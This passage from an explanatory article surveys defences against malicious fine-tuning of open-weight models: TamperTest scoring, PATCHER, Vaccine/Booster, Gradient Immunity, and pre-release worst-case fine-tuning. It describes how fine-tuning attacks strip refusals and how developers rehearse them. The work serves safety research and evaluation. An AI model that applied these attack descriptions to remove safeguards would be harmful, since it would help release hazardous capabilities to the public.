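and then take the area under that curve. Capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. Safety is the share of questions that the model gets wrong on WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biology knowledge.

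They multiply the two at each step because separate averages could hide a failure. A model could be perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the run, then fully capable but unsafe for the second half. Both averages would be 0.5, and their product would be 0.25. The product at every step would be zero, which better describes a model that was never safe and useful at the same time.

The researchers fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and tested them every 100 steps. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini ranked first, with 0.358 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3 scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training, which disturbs activations during training as Vaccine does, and 0.297 with representation rerouting. An undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. With 100 questions per test, the differences between the three Llama models are too small to rank them.

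TAR came last with 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, while guessing would get 25%. Its average capability was 0.144. Scores below chance suggest that the model often failed to give a valid answer, much as it did in TamperBench.

TamperTest's first two measurements are at steps 0 and 100, so it can't show what happens in the first few steps. A model whose score drops from 0.4 to 0.1 at step 6 gets the same result as one whose score drops by the same amount at step 94. Llama-2's refusals had almost entirely gone by step 6, but this test wouldn't have shown the change until step 100.

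Testing after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps would fill that gap. The final score would still hide early failures, because the first ten steps make up only 2% of a 500-step run. Plotting the results against the number of steps on a logarithmic scale would show those failures much more clearly.

TamperTest is also a poor measure of refusals because it scores safety with multiple-choice biology questions, which ordinary chat models answer without refusing. A model can score as safe simply because it knows little biology. The framework allows other safety measures, and one based on harmful requests would test refusals better.

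### Newer hardened models

PATCHER, the method proposed in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* in June 2026, rehearses much longer attacks than TAR. It fine-tunes a copy on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 steps of safety training it minimises

½ · L(θ + δ) + ½ · L(θ)

so that the model learns to refuse both as it is and with the damage added. Then it computes a new δ and repeats the cycle, 15 times in all. Reusing each δ keeps the cost down to a little over twice that of ordinary safety training.

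The paper proves a bound on the relative error of the gradient that such a defence trains on. For a small learning rate η, the bound is approximately

η · ( M₋ · T + M₊ · G · (T − R) )

where T is the number of steps in the real attack and R the number in the rehearsal. M₋ and M₊ describe how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and G limits the ratio between their gradients. A longer rehearsal shrinks the second term, which disappears when R equals T. The first term remains and grows with the length of the attack. The proof also assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the rehearsal, which no developer can ensure.

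In experiments, rehearsals of 50 steps gave little protection. Longer rehearsals gave more, up to about 300 steps, where the benefit levelled off. In the main test, the researchers safety-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B themselves and later attacked it by updating all its weights. The table gives harmful-response rates after the attack, averaged over three benchmarks, according to five judge models.

| Judge | Safety training only | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
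|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 49.6% | 38.2% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 15.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 36.1% | 24.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 41.2% | 27.6% | 11.5% |

PATCHER had the lowest rate under every judge. Its lead over plain safety training was 30 points with Qwen3-Max, the judge used for the paper's main results, but only three to six points with the other four. One person's labels on 650 answers agreed fairly well with Qwen3-Max, so the larger figure may be right. Vaccine and Booster did worse than no special defence under all five judges. TAR did worse still, with rates of 80% to 94% on the three benchmarks under Qwen3-Max, although the researchers had shortened its training to match the budget of the other methods.

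PATCHER's protection also depended on the attacker's data. After fine-tuning on a dataset unlike the one in the rehearsals, the model gave harmful answers to 71.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 76.1% for plain safety training. On Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful answers after the usual attack was still 56.4%, down from 90.7%. PATCHER also made prompt attacks less successful, but it fell far short of preventing attackers from making the model harmful.

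In September 2026, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combined Vaccine and Booster in one training step. The step computes the safety gradient with the model's activations disturbed, then adds Booster's term. It takes about four times as much computation as a step of ordinary safety training. Before the attack, all three versions of Llama-2-7B refused every test request. The attack then trained them on 500 harmful examples.

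| Defence | Refusals after attack | OpenAI moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | 20% | 0.315 |
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 |

The combination had the safest content and the fewest refusals, which would fit the idea that the two parts protect different things. But the test had only ten requests, so the gap between 50% and 20% is three answers. A second run of the combination with the same settings kept 40% of refusals. The test also had no undefended model for comparison, and PATCHER's results make it uncertain whether any of the three beat ordinary safety training.

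The simulated attack was also very short. Its length, ε, was 0.1, about the distance one Adam step at the actual attack's learning rate would move the 25 million adapter weights. Booster therefore prepared the model for roughly one step of a much longer run.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to stop harmful examples from producing a gradient in the first place. They add a layer after the model's last ordinary one that computes

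output = (h W hᵀ) h

from an activation h and a fixed matrix W. Every term of the gradient passed back through this layer contains hW or hWᵀ. The researchers choose W to make both close to zero for harmful text, and a cut-off blocks whatever gradient remains. A second added component restores the model's normal output. Unlike a KL penalty, this would act on the very first step.

The attack success rate stayed close to its original level in six tests. But the method depends on the attacker leaving the added layer in place. The developer would have to enforce this by encryption or similar means, because with fully open weights the attacker can delete the layer and train as usual.

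### Attacking a model before releasing it

Since no defence reliably survives fine-tuning, some developers assume that refusals will be removed and study what the model could do without them. In August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking competitions in a coding environment.

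The resulting versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, gpt-oss might add slightly to what was possible with other open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level. OpenAI kept the altered versions private. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but not the decision to release the weights.

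This approach doesn't depend on refusals lasting. Microsoft researchers later removed most of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals by training on one prompt, but OpenAI's risk estimate had not relied on those refusals. Such an estimate depends on how strong the developer's own attack is. A weak attack would make any model look safe, and outsiders may find better training methods after the weights are public, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

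Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the same practice for the company's Inkling models in July 2026, and concludes that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in open models. The company fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and found them no more capable in dangerous areas than existing open models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that auditors get full access to open models, because tests of inputs and outputs can't show what a modified model would do.

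When many developers compare their new models with existing open ones, small increases in risk can accumulate, because each release raises the baseline for the next comparison. Thinking Machines considers the comparison necessary but not sufficient, and proposes opening access in stages, starting with monitored use.

The company is also interested in removing dangerous material from the pretraining data. Early work suggests that this can reduce a model's hazardous knowledge without harming unrelated abilities. A few gradient steps can't bring back facts a model never learned, although an attacker could still teach it those facts, and a capable enough model might infer some of them.
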